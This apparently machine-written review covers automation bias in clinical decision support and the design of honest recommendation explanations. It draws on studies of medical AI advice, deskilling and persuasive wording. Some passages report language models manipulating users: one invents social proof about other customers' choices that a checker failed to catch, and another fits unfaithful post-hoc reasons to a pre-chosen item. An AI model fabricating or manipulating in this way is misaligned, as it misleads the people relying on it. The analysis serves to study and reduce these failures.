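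Comparing experts' decisions with and without advice shows whether the advice caused their errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites older research on software that marks suspicious areas on X-ray images. In that research, wrong prompts made readers miss cancers that they had identified correctly without the software.

### How often this happens in practice

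Experimenters plant far more errors than a good system makes, so their results are a poor guide to how often patients are harmed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, they had been right without it. Across the whole trial, more diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI than from right to wrong.

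Twelve errors in 5,264 readings is a small harm to accept for a gain in accuracy. But at most 39 of those 120 readings can have been right without the AI, since 81 were wrong. Pathologists therefore adopted the model's error at least 31% of the time when they would have been right without it. The total harm was small because the model was rarely wrong, so it could grow quickly if the same pathologists used a worse model.

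*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that found the same trade-off. Correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably this means the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Incorrect support lowered accuracy below what the professionals achieved without help. The review adds that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

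Doctors may also ignore what a system gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from notes by those who did not. This is decent evidence that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale. The trial compared notes in general, so it can't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

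### When experts reject good advice

Professionals also make the opposite error. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student followed good practice. In four of the five conditions, they received advice, with different kinds of explanation, from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

The paper reports average over-reliance of 66% for tutors and 74% for lay people, and average under-reliance of 19.5% and 13.1%. These averages include the condition in which participants saw no advice. Excluding that condition, over-reliance was about 70% for tutors and 80% for lay people, and under-reliance was 18% and 11%.

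The tutors and the lay people were about equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Sensitivity, which measures this ability, is about 0.4 for both groups when calculated from these averages. The tutors were more reluctant to accept suggestions of either kind, and because most of the advice was right, this made them slightly less accurate than the lay people.

The study is weak evidence about experts, since the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without the AI, did no better than lay people. Still, it shows why a hospital shouldn't take frequent refusals as proof that its doctors are exercising judgement. A doctor who refuses one suggestion in five at random would look independent in the log without helping any patients.

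### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A good expert sometimes delays a decision. The doctor with the antibiotic screen could wait for a laboratory culture or call an infection specialist, but a screen with a drug name and an "accept" button makes these options easy to forget.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether available advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be sensible.

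In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Having the AI also made people more confident and less accurate. Without payment for accuracy, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

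Three of the experiments also tested payment. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last of these experiments, the advice appeared automatically, as it would on the antibiotic screen. Paid participants declined 39% of questions without advice and 7% with it. At the reported accuracy, those who saw the advice would have lost about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for those who didn't. But payment also made people override the AI more often, so they could still use their own judgement when they had a reason to.

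The participants were lay people answering film trivia with 39 cents at stake. A doctor has more to lose, and professionals have training and routines for handling uncertainty, such as ordering a test. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. It might be weaker, because people would know more about the topic, or stronger, because they would have good reason to trust the advice. A hospital can measure the effect among its own doctors by counting how often they order a test or ask a colleague before choosing a drug, with and without the suggestion.

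### Loss of skill

Automation bias harms a patient when the system is wrong, but a doctor's loss of skill at the task can harm patients even when the system is switched off.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed before the AI was introduced with 648 performed without it afterwards. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

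In this observational study, the patients, workload or mix of doctors may have changed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they had no comparable centres that never introduced the AI, so they couldn't tell whether detection would have fallen anyway. A randomised trial designed to estimate Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, which remains after the help is gone, would provide stronger evidence.

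Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They kept using the AI for other patients, and may have searched less carefully out of habit when it was off. Their attention might recover after a week without the AI, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

The study used no badges or counters, so it can't show that persuasive cues cause loss of skill. Such cues could contribute by leading doctors to work through fewer cases themselves, but this is a guess. This possible effect matters most for junior doctors, who may never acquire the skill if they accept suggestions from their first day.

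### Which experiments tested a cue

Most of these experiments varied whether advice was present or whether it was right. Only a few varied what the screen showed about the source of the advice or about other doctors.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, came close to testing social proof. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, or an AI's suggestion with or without an explanation. The AI's suggestions shifted the doctors' choices significantly, but the other doctors' doses did not.

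The colleagues' doses were real prescriptions, so they were probably closer to what the participants would have chosen anyway, which left less room for a shift. The result therefore doesn't show that colleagues have less influence than an AI. Sepsis dosing also has no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether either source improved the decisions.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* varied whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. All the advice was correct, so the study could not measure over-reliance.

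*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial of cues meant to make doctors more careful. In the trial, 72 physicians judged six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher. The benchmark figure was the same for sound and flawed recommendations, so the traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, but the trial tested the two cues together.

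| Study | Participants | What varied | Wrong suggestions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | AI or radiologist label; correctness | Yes |
| *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* | Physicians | AI or radiologist label; marks on the X-ray | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive care doctors | Colleagues' doses, AI doses or neither | No agreed right dose |
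| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | 72 physicians | Accuracy figure and traffic light | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Correctness | Yes |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | Correctness | Yes |
| *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | 259 clinicians | Whether the AI could withhold a prediction | Yes |
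| Chen and colleagues | 47 tutors, 48 lay people | Presence of advice; type of explanation | Yes |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 lay people | Presence of advice; payment | Nearly all |

Gaube and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the test the antibiotic screen needs, because it independently varied the advice's source label and its correctness. Its null result is some evidence against the idea that labels matter to professionals. But both labels named a source that doctors might respect, and nobody saw unlabelled advice. The estimates are also imprecise. Confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors are wide enough that the odds ratio for the effect of the advice's accuracy could be less than half as large under one label as under the other.

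None of these experiments gave professionals both right and wrong suggestions, with and without an expert endorsement or a count of colleagues who had accepted them. The claim that such cues make experts accept more wrong suggestions is therefore an inference from evidence that cues can change what lay people choose and that professionals often follow wrong advice that carries no cues.

The inference is plausible but could be wrong. Professionals may already give advice so much weight that a badge adds nothing, or they may know too much about how hospitals produce badges to be impressed by one. A hospital considering a badge should test it on its own doctors before assuming either.

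### Signs that judgement is weakening

Faster acceptance is the easiest warning sign to see in the logs. Some of it is harmless, because doctors get quicker with any new screen, so the team should look separately at difficult cases, such as patients with kidney failure. If doctors accept suggestions for those patients as quickly as for simple ones, they have probably stopped checking. Suggestions can also influence doctors without making them faster. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without the AI, yet its suggestions still shifted their doses.

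A drop in the number of records that doctors open before accepting is a more specific sign. The allergy list and earlier culture results matter most, because they can show that the drug is wrong. A drop in clicks on the system's own explanations is harder to interpret. The 14 intensive care clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues) valued explanations when they were getting to know a tool, and needed them less as it became familiar.

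The team should also compare how often doctors refuse a suggestion with how often the system is wrong. Fewer refusals are good news if the system has improved, and a warning if an audit finds as many wrong suggestions as before. The two rates also give a minimum for over-reliance:

over-reliance ≥ 1 − (share of suggestions refused ÷ share of suggestions that are wrong)

Suppose 10% of suggestions are wrong and doctors refuse 4% of all suggestions. Even if every suggestion they refuse is wrong, they still accept 60% of the wrong ones. The true figure will usually be higher, because doctors will also refuse some good suggestions.

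Averages can hide the doctors who need help, such as the 28% of radiologists who caught neither wrong suggestion. The team should also look at individual doctors' patterns, but not use them in performance reviews. A doctor who expects to have to justify every refusal will refuse less often, so the log will show less disagreement even if the doctor's opinion of the drug hasn't changed.

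## Writing explanations that inform as well as persuade

In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl asked 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommender, how likely they would be to see a film after reading each of 21 explanations. The users never learned the title. A simple chart of similar users' ratings scored highest, followed by a statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the user's own ratings. A statement that critics recommended the film scored slightly lower than a recommendation with no explanation.

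The experiment measured only how persuasive the explanations were, because the film's title was hidden and participants couldn't find out whether it was worth seeing. The most persuasive explanation was a chart of the kind that later led people to overrate books in Bilgic and Mooney's test of promotion and satisfaction. The second most persuasive cited the system's track record, which is good evidence for a suggestion if the figure is real. An explanation can therefore both persuade and inform, provided that it is less persuasive when the suggestion is worse.

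### How true reasons oversell

An explanation can oversell a drug even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the system compares a suggested antibiotic with its closest alternative on ten separate points, such as side effects, price and number of daily doses. A good suggestion has a 70% chance of being better on each point, and a poor one has a 30% chance. The screen shows only three points, all ones on which the suggestion is better.

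Almost every good suggestion has at least three results in its favour, but so do 62% of poor ones. By Bayes' theorem, seeing three favourable results picked by the system should raise a doctor's confidence that the suggestion is good from 50% to only 62%. A doctor who mistakes them for a fair sample will raise it to 93%. If the system can pick from 20 results instead of ten, 96% of poor suggestions have at least three in their favour, so the three it shows are almost no evidence that the suggestion is good. A doctor who saw all ten results, seven for the drug and three against, could be 97% sure that the suggestion is good.

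Explanations can also borrow authority, as the specialists' badge does. For example, a screen might show "guidelines support this drug" for a patient with kidney failure, even though the guidelines exclude such patients.

### Reasons the ranking used

A fluent explanation may also have nothing to do with why the system ranked the item first. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, distinguish factuality from faithfulness. An explanation is factual if it contains no falsehoods, for instance about the item, and faithful if it fairly represents the actual reasons for the recommendation.

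One example is a system that recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar tastes liked it. An explanation that the system chose the film for its spy hero would describe the film accurately but give the wrong reason for the recommendation, because the system never looked at the plot. In another example, the explanation given to a fan of *Casino Royale* is that the film is "also in Paris", which is a factual error.

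On the antibiotic screen, suppose the ranking uses only local prescribing habits and a database entry on kidney safety, and the entry is wrong.

| Explanation | True of the drug? | True of the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| "First because doctors here often prescribe it" | Yes | Yes |
| "First because it reaches high levels in the kidney" | Yes | No, the system has no such data |
| "First because it is safe in kidney failure" | No | Yes, the database has a wrong entry |
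| "First because it works within an hour" | No | No |

The false claim about kidney failure gives the doctor a chance to catch the system's mistake. The true claim about drug levels is more dangerous in one respect, because a doctor who checks it will find it correct and may assume the system accounted for how the drug works in the kidney.

A designer should begin with the reasons that drove the ranking, and use "because" only for those. Other useful facts can go under a heading such as "Also worth knowing". Maes and colleagues allow a faithful explanation to leave out inessential detail, so it doesn't need to describe every calculation.

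Some systems are too complex for anyone to see directly why they recommended something, so a second program constructs a plausible justification from the output. Developers can test this justification by removing the stated reason from the input and running the ranking again. If the recommended drug's score doesn't change, the reason probably played no part, although other data may have carried the same information.

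### Reasons against

Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, built a recommender that gives reasons against its own suggestions. Their main method treats a reason for a rival as a reason against the suggestion, unless it applies to both:

reasons against A = (reasons for B or C or any other rival) − (reasons for A)

If the green phone has a long-lasting battery and the red one doesn't, the battery is a reason against the red phone. In 100 simulated requests to a university course recommender, this method found a reason against 85% of the suggestions and a reason in favour of 79%. A stricter method, which counted only reasons that favoured every rival, found none.

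The method misses any flaw that all the options share. If every drug on the list is dangerous in kidney failure, no rival has an advantage, so the screen shows no warning. Polleti and colleagues also considered reasons that count against an item without favouring any rival, but skipped them because "not this item" was too vague to program. In medicine these may be the most important reasons, such as a reason to wait for culture results before prescribing anything. A clinical system needs a separate list of contraindications, the conditions in which a drug is unsafe.

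Polleti and colleagues then tested the idea on 31 undergraduates with a mock shop for smartphones. Each student chose a phone after seeing one reason for each recommendation, then chose again after seeing one reason for and one against. Most said they were more inclined to follow the recommendation when the explanation included a reason against it. Some wrote that this made them feel less misled.

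The paper claims significant improvements but reports no significance test. The one-sided version always came first, and every survey statement was worded in favour of the balanced version, which inflates its scores if students tend to agree with whatever they read. After seeing the reasons against, 45% of the 31 people changed their choice. With a sample this small, the true share could be between about 29% and 62%, and some may have switched just because they got a second look. The paper doesn't report whether they switched to better phones.

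The experiment gives no sign that including reasons against a suggestion made it less persuasive, but it is too weak to rule this out. In a 1999 meta-analysis of research on persuasion in general, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised objections without refuting them were usually less persuasive. An honest explanation can't refute a valid objection, so a hospital that includes such objections should expect somewhat fewer of its suggestions to be accepted.

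A company that learns it can sell more by being candid may start admitting harmless flaws. A shop that says an item is "only available in two colours" sounds honest without losing sales. The explanation should instead give the reason against the suggestion that would most often change the user's decision. Users learn little from seeing just any reason against a suggestion, since a program that finds one for 85% of its suggestions will find one for most of the good ones too.

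### Uncertainty, the runner-up and money

A statement of uncertainty is most useful when it gives the user something specific to check. For example, a doctor who reads "the last kidney test is five months old" knows to order a new one.

The wording should also be less confident when the prediction is less certain. Maes and colleagues mention this as a way to make explanations of uncertain predictions less persuasive. They warn against confusing the recommender's confidence in an item with a language model's confidence in its text, which is based on the probability it assigned to each next word. A language model can assign high probability to the words that finish a sentence about a drug, even if the recommender scored that drug only slightly above the alternatives.

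Next, the explanation should show the nearest alternative and what would make it rank first. An explanation such as "Drug B would rank first if kidney function were low" lets a doctor who knows that the patient has kidney disease correct the ranking in seconds. The alternative has to be the actual runner-up, because a designer who picks it by hand could choose a clearly inferior option to make the recommendation look better, as shops have long done with products.

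Finally, the explanation should disclose any commercial interest and its effect. A user who sees only a "sponsored" label can't tell whether the payment moved the item up from second place or from fortieth. The developers can run the ranking without the payment and show what would have come first. EU consumer law already prohibits traders from hiding payments for a higher place in search results. In a hospital, the interest may be a legitimate discount from a supplier, but the doctor should still know that the system chose between two drugs based on the hospital's budget.

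### When a language model writes the explanation

A pharmacist can read and approve 30 fixed sentences before any doctor sees them, but usually nobody reviews the new explanations that a large language model can write for every patient and doctor. The model can also adapt its reasons and tone to each user, which used to require a human salesperson. Maes and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which inaccurate explanations from a language model could persuade people more than accurate ones.

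In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated such a salesperson. One language model played the recommender and another played a customer with an assigned personality. The recommender could use six strategies: credible facts, authority, social proof, emotional appeal, relevance to the user's tastes and logical argument.

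In one conversation, the customer asks for the date, and the recommender gives it and then brings up the film *New Shaolin Temple*. The customer prefers dramas to action films. The recommender replies that the film also has elements of drama, and the customer agrees to consider it. The researchers had chosen the film before the conversation began, so the customer's love of drama did not influence the choice. The model only had to find a reason that this customer would accept. Any system that chooses the item first and has a model justify it afterwards risks giving unfaithful explanations, even if every statement about the item is true.

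Zhao and colleagues conclude that emotional appeal is the most effective strategy. Their evidence is that the recommender used it most often, which may only reflect how the model tends to write. The customers were all simulated, and their personalities were only moderately recognisable. When another model classified traits as high or low from the conversations, its scores averaged about 0.68, compared with roughly 0.5 for guessing. The study shows that a model can vary its pitch, but not which pitch works on people.

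A safer design does not let the model choose the reasons. The ranking program passes it a short list of reasons and verified facts, and the model only turns them into readable sentences. A checker then splits the text into claims and compares each with the list before the user sees it. Checking against medical facts alone would catch factual errors but miss unfaithful reasons that are medically correct.

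The scope of the check also matters. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) inadvertently show this in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*. They asked 529 people online to choose an instant coffee or a Vienna hotel from four options that matched their stated preferences about equally well. Two of the four had a green feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. A language model wrote every explanation during the session and described the greener options differently for each group.

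| Explanation of the greener options | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| How well the item fits the user's preferences | 51% |
| The same, plus the green feature stated plainly | 54% |
| The same, plus the feature's benefit to the world | 69% |
| The same, plus a claim that others chose the item for it | 67% |

Another language model checked only the claims about the green feature and judged 99.2% of them to be supported. One explanation read "Customers browsing similar full-bodied blends have also widely chosen this product", but the paper describes no data on what customers had chosen. The model that wrote it had been instructed to include a concrete observation about other customers' behaviour, and the products had fictional brand names, so it apparently made the claim up. Explanations containing invented social proof can therefore score almost perfectly for factual support if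 the audit doesn't check claims about other customers.

### Persuasion for a good end

Many people will find the 69% encouraging. Greener packaging is a better cause than selling seat upgrades. Halimeh and colleagues changed only the wording and left every option available, and the greener items fitted people's preferences as well as the others did. People who read about the benefit found the choice easier, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale, and were just as satisfied with it. Since a designer has to word the explanation somehow, it may seem reasonable to choose the wording that helps the planet.

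The best reply is that the user should have chosen the goal. The system asked people about roast and caffeine, or about pools and restaurants, but never whether they wanted to shop sustainably. Anyone who did could have acted on the plain statement, which came with the same green badge as the persuasive versions. Yet the plain statement and the badge together raised the share by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The persuasive wording added another 15 points, and a seller could use that wording just as well for something the buyer doesn't want.

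One fair defence of vivid wording is that people who care about the environment often fail to act on it, and the wording helps them do what they already want. If so, the wording should mostly have influenced people with strong environmental values. Halimeh and colleagues measured these values and found that the effect remained after adjusting for them. They take this as a sign that the explanations also influenced people who weren't already inclined to choose green options. But the adjustment can't show whose choices changed, which would require comparing the effect between people with strong and weak values.

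The satisfaction scores don't settle the matter either, because the choices were hypothetical and participants never tried the coffee or the hotel. People may also have found the choice easier because they stopped weighing the options.

A simple solution is to ask users once whether they want greener options to come first. If they agree, a sentence about landfill reminds them of a goal they chose. Others will decline, and their packaging will still cause harm. A tax or a packaging rule is a better response to that harm than wording designed to work unnoticed, because people can see and oppose it. Halimeh and colleagues themselves want designers to be open about persuasive intent, and cite evidence that nudges often keep working after disclosure. If this also holds for explanations, designers gain very little by hiding their intent.

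Explanations are harder to write in health care because doctors have already accepted some goals that benefit people other than the patient. A hospital may want them to prescribe narrow antibiotics, which kill fewer kinds of bacteria and so slow the spread of resistance. If the narrow drug works equally well for this patient, the explanation can include resistance as a reason without disadvantaging anyone. If it works slightly less well, the patient receives slightly less effective treatment for the benefit of future patients. The explanation has to state this, because a warm sentence about protecting antibiotics for our grandchildren would hide the one fact the patient might object to.

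### Reasons that match the user's values

A language model that knows what someone cares about can use that to argue for almost anything. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a dilemma about whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. One adviser can recommend the party because being there shows care, while another can recommend staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

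In a study by Park and colleagues, 121 participants filled in a values questionnaire and then chose among three AI advisers for each of eight dilemmas. In 40% of choices, they preferred the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that people may welcome an alternative if its reasons rest on values they hold.

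A simpler explanation is that people chose advisers for their decisions and ignored their reasons. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same decision, so anyone who favoured the other decision had only one adviser to choose. If 40% of choices went to that adviser and the rest were split evenly between the other two, the result would be 40%, 30% and 30%, almost exactly what the study found. A fourth adviser, with the opposite decision and different values, would have made it possible to distinguish the two explanations.

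The preference also faded when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first. For those tasks, people chose to consult no adviser 12% of the time and to let none act on their behalf 38% of the time. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed the advice, and the dilemmas had no right answers. We don't yet know whether reasons fitted to a doctor's values would make the doctor accept more wrong suggestions. Until someone tests this, a clinical system should tailor its explanations to the patient's condition, not to the doctor's personality.

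### Rewriting a sales pitch

Suppose the antibiotic screen shows this explanation: "Drug A is the ideal choice for your patient. Trusted by specialists and most of your colleagues, it fights infection fast and needs just one dose a day."

A balanced version, with invented facts, might read: "The system ranks drug A first because it was active in 88 of 100 recent local samples, the patient has no recorded allergy to it, and it costs the hospital less. Drug B was active in 91 of 100 samples, but the difference is too small to show which drug is more active. B would rank first if the two cost the same. Drug A can build up in patients with poor kidney function, and this patient's last kidney test is five months old. Patients take A once a day and B three times a day."

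| Sales pitch | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "The ideal choice" | Claims certainty about a near tie | Gives both sample results |
| "Trusted by specialists" | Doesn't reveal what they reviewed | Removes the claim |
| "And most of your colleagues" | Counts people who had already seen the suggestion | Removes the claim |
| "Fights infection fast" | Gives a reason that the ranking never used | Gives the local samples, which it did use |
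| "Just one dose a day" | Presents a convenience as a reason for the ranking | Moves it to the end, beside B's three doses |
| No reason against | Hides the fact most likely to change the decision | Adds the kidney warning and the date of the test |
| No mention of price | Hides what put A first | States the price difference and its effect |

The kidney warning will lead some doctors to reject a drug that would have been fine, an error called under-reliance. The team can limit this by showing the warning only when the patient's kidney test is old or the result is poor. A doctor whose patient had a normal result yesterday doesn't need it.

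The balanced version is also about three times as long as the pitch, and a busy doctor may not read it. A shorter one could read, "Active locally: A 88%, B 91%. Price puts A first. Check kidneys: last test five months ago." This leaves out the number of doses and puts the rest one click away. It keeps the price and the kidney test because those two facts are the most likely to make the doctor choose B.

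## Choosing when to show the suggestion and its reasons

The short explanation on the antibiotic screen is a warning to check the patient's kidneys, because the last test is five months old. A doctor who reads the test results before seeing any suggestion may notice the date unprompted, but one who sees "drug A" first may already be thinking about the dose when the warning appears. The order in which the screen shows this information can therefore affect the decision, and designers have five main orders to choose from.

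| Order | What it protects | Time and effort | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | Speed, and patients whose doctor would have missed the right drug | Least | Highest, for wrong suggestions too |
| User's judgement first | The user's own reading of the case | A full decision before any help | Lower for wrong suggestions, perhaps for right ones too |
| Evidence without a suggestion | The user's own standard of proof | Most | Nothing to accept |
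| Short reason, more on request | The user's attention | Little, unless the user asks for more | High if the short version hides problems |
| No suggestion when the system is unsure | Decisions in cases where the system is weakest | More work on the hardest cases | Depends on how expert users think they are |

### Making the user think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist, a pause or a request to rule out an alternative, that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors used these steps to try to reduce diagnostic errors before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried them with AI suggestions in *To Trust or to Think*.

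Their 199 online participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to do one of three things before seeing it: wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer, which they could then revise.

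| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the 19-point gain on those meals should have raised the total by nearly 5 points. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time after a forced step, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion at once. This is a rough calculation and the difference may be chance, but it suggests that under-reliance cancelled most of the benefit.

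If those figures held elsewhere, a forced step would raise accuracy only when the share of wrong suggestions, w, satisfied

19 × w > 5 × (1 − w)

which means that more than about 21% of suggestions would have to be wrong. If an error on a wrong suggestion does three times as much harm as an error on a right one, the threshold falls to about 8%. Meals are a poor guide to the exact thresholds for antibiotics, but a hospital can work out its own in the same way. Many systems will be accurate enough that forcing doctors to stop and think in every case does more harm than good.

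The three forced steps did not differ significantly in their effects. The delay is the hardest to defend in a hospital, because it takes 30 seconds whether or not the doctor uses them to think, and the message shown meanwhile, "AI is processing the image", was untrue. A button takes almost no time or effort to use, but it may not protect much. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, just being able to consult an AI made people stop admitting that they didn't know.

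To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forced steps raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second rise was not significant. They conclude that the steps mostly help people who already like to think. The evidence for this is weak, because both groups got much better at finding the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points. Judging by the standard errors, chance could explain the difference between the groups' gains on either measure.

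The participants who enjoyed thinking also trusted and liked the forced designs less than the immediate ones. Across the whole sample, people performed best when suggestions were wrong with the designs they trusted and liked least. A hospital that chose a design by satisfaction survey could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through.

In a later, more encouraging experiment by Tao and colleagues, having to write down their reasons made students better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. Perhaps writing a reason directs people's attention to the suggestion, whereas they may not use the extra time that a delay gives them.

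### Evidence without a suggestion

A designer can also leave out the suggestion and instead help the user weigh the evidence, an approach Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven support. They compared it with recommendations in an experiment with 290 lay people in the UK. Participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. In each puzzle, they saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's output was right 70% of the time.

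The five groups differed significantly in their criterion (c, how much evidence people needed before deciding that a theme was present), but not in overall accuracy or sensitivity (d′, how well people told present themes from absent ones).

| Support | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | – |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
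| Recommendation, plus alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Recommendation, plus explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |

Equal accuracy can hide such a shift. In an invented example, two doctors each see 100 patients who have a bacterial infection and 100 who don't, and both have a sensitivity of 1. Their criteria differ by 0.34, the largest shift in the experiment.

| | Criterion 0.17 | Criterion −0.17 |
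|---|---|---|
| Infections missed | 37 | 25 |
| Patients treated needlessly | 25 | 37 |
| Correct decisions | 138 of 200 | 138 of 200 |

One doctor leaves 12 more infected patients untreated and the other gives antibiotics to 12 more healthy patients, but a test that counted only correct decisions would find no difference between them. Which doctor is better depends on how harmful each error is. Benk and Miller describe the lower criterion as a hidden bias, but their participants were very cautious to begin with, so some may have needed to say yes more often.

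The clearest result is that the explanation didn't protect people. Those who got one with their recommendation shifted the most. Between the practice and test rounds, both they and the people who got only a recommendation became even more ready to see a theme. The advantage of showing evidence alone is less certain, because its difference from showing only a recommendation, 0.10, has a p-value of about 0.1, calculated from the reported standard errors.

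The paper also claims that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but its "experts" were lay participants who knew more about such puzzles. Participants' knowledge did not predict their criterion, but supporting the claim would require showing that recommendations shifted more and less knowledgeable participants equally.

People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. The same delay on each of 50 prescriptions a day would add 16 minutes to a doctor's work.

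Leaving out the recommendation doesn't remove the screen's influence either. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive care physicians to think aloud while deciding how they would treat four sepsis patients from old hospital records. For one patient, 19 physicians saw a screen that mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve considered diuretics and nine chose to give them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. One physician said the idea might not have come up otherwise. Nobody knows the best treatment for that case, so the mention may have made these decisions better or worse.

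In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi proposes replacing the single recommendation with two opposing arguments, as in a court. In a pilot, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays and recorded a diagnosis and their confidence. They then saw two marked-up images, one with the case for a fracture and one with the case against, and could change their minds. Fregosi calls the preliminary findings encouraging, but predicts that in a larger study a single recommendation will produce more accurate diagnoses than the opposing arguments. The arguments are meant to persuade and are "not necessarily factual". If the evidence strongly favours one drug, two equally forceful arguments would make the choice look closer than it is.

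### Showing reasons in stages

A staged explanation starts with a short reason and adds detail when the user asks for it. The idea comes from progressive disclosure, a principle that designers of early office computers followed when they hid advanced controls until people needed them. Springer and Whittaker (2018) applied this principle to explanations in *Progressive Disclosure*, after studying a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was.

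In their first study, 74 people used two versions of the program to write about an emotional experience. One version showed only an overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its contribution to that rating. People expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 people preferred each version. Thirteen found the colours distracting, though a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

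Other reasons for preferring the plain version are more worrying. Nearly a quarter of the people who chose it thought that it considered the text as a whole, although both versions added up the same word scores. The plain version also hid apparent mistakes that the colours exposed, such as treating "isolated" as unimportant in a sad story.

For their second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students, some of whom saw the coloured words only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student, having seen the words, tried to press the button again to find out more. This suggested a design in which each press reveals another layer:

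1. The rating alone.
2. A sentence on how the program calculated it.
3. The few words that mattered most.
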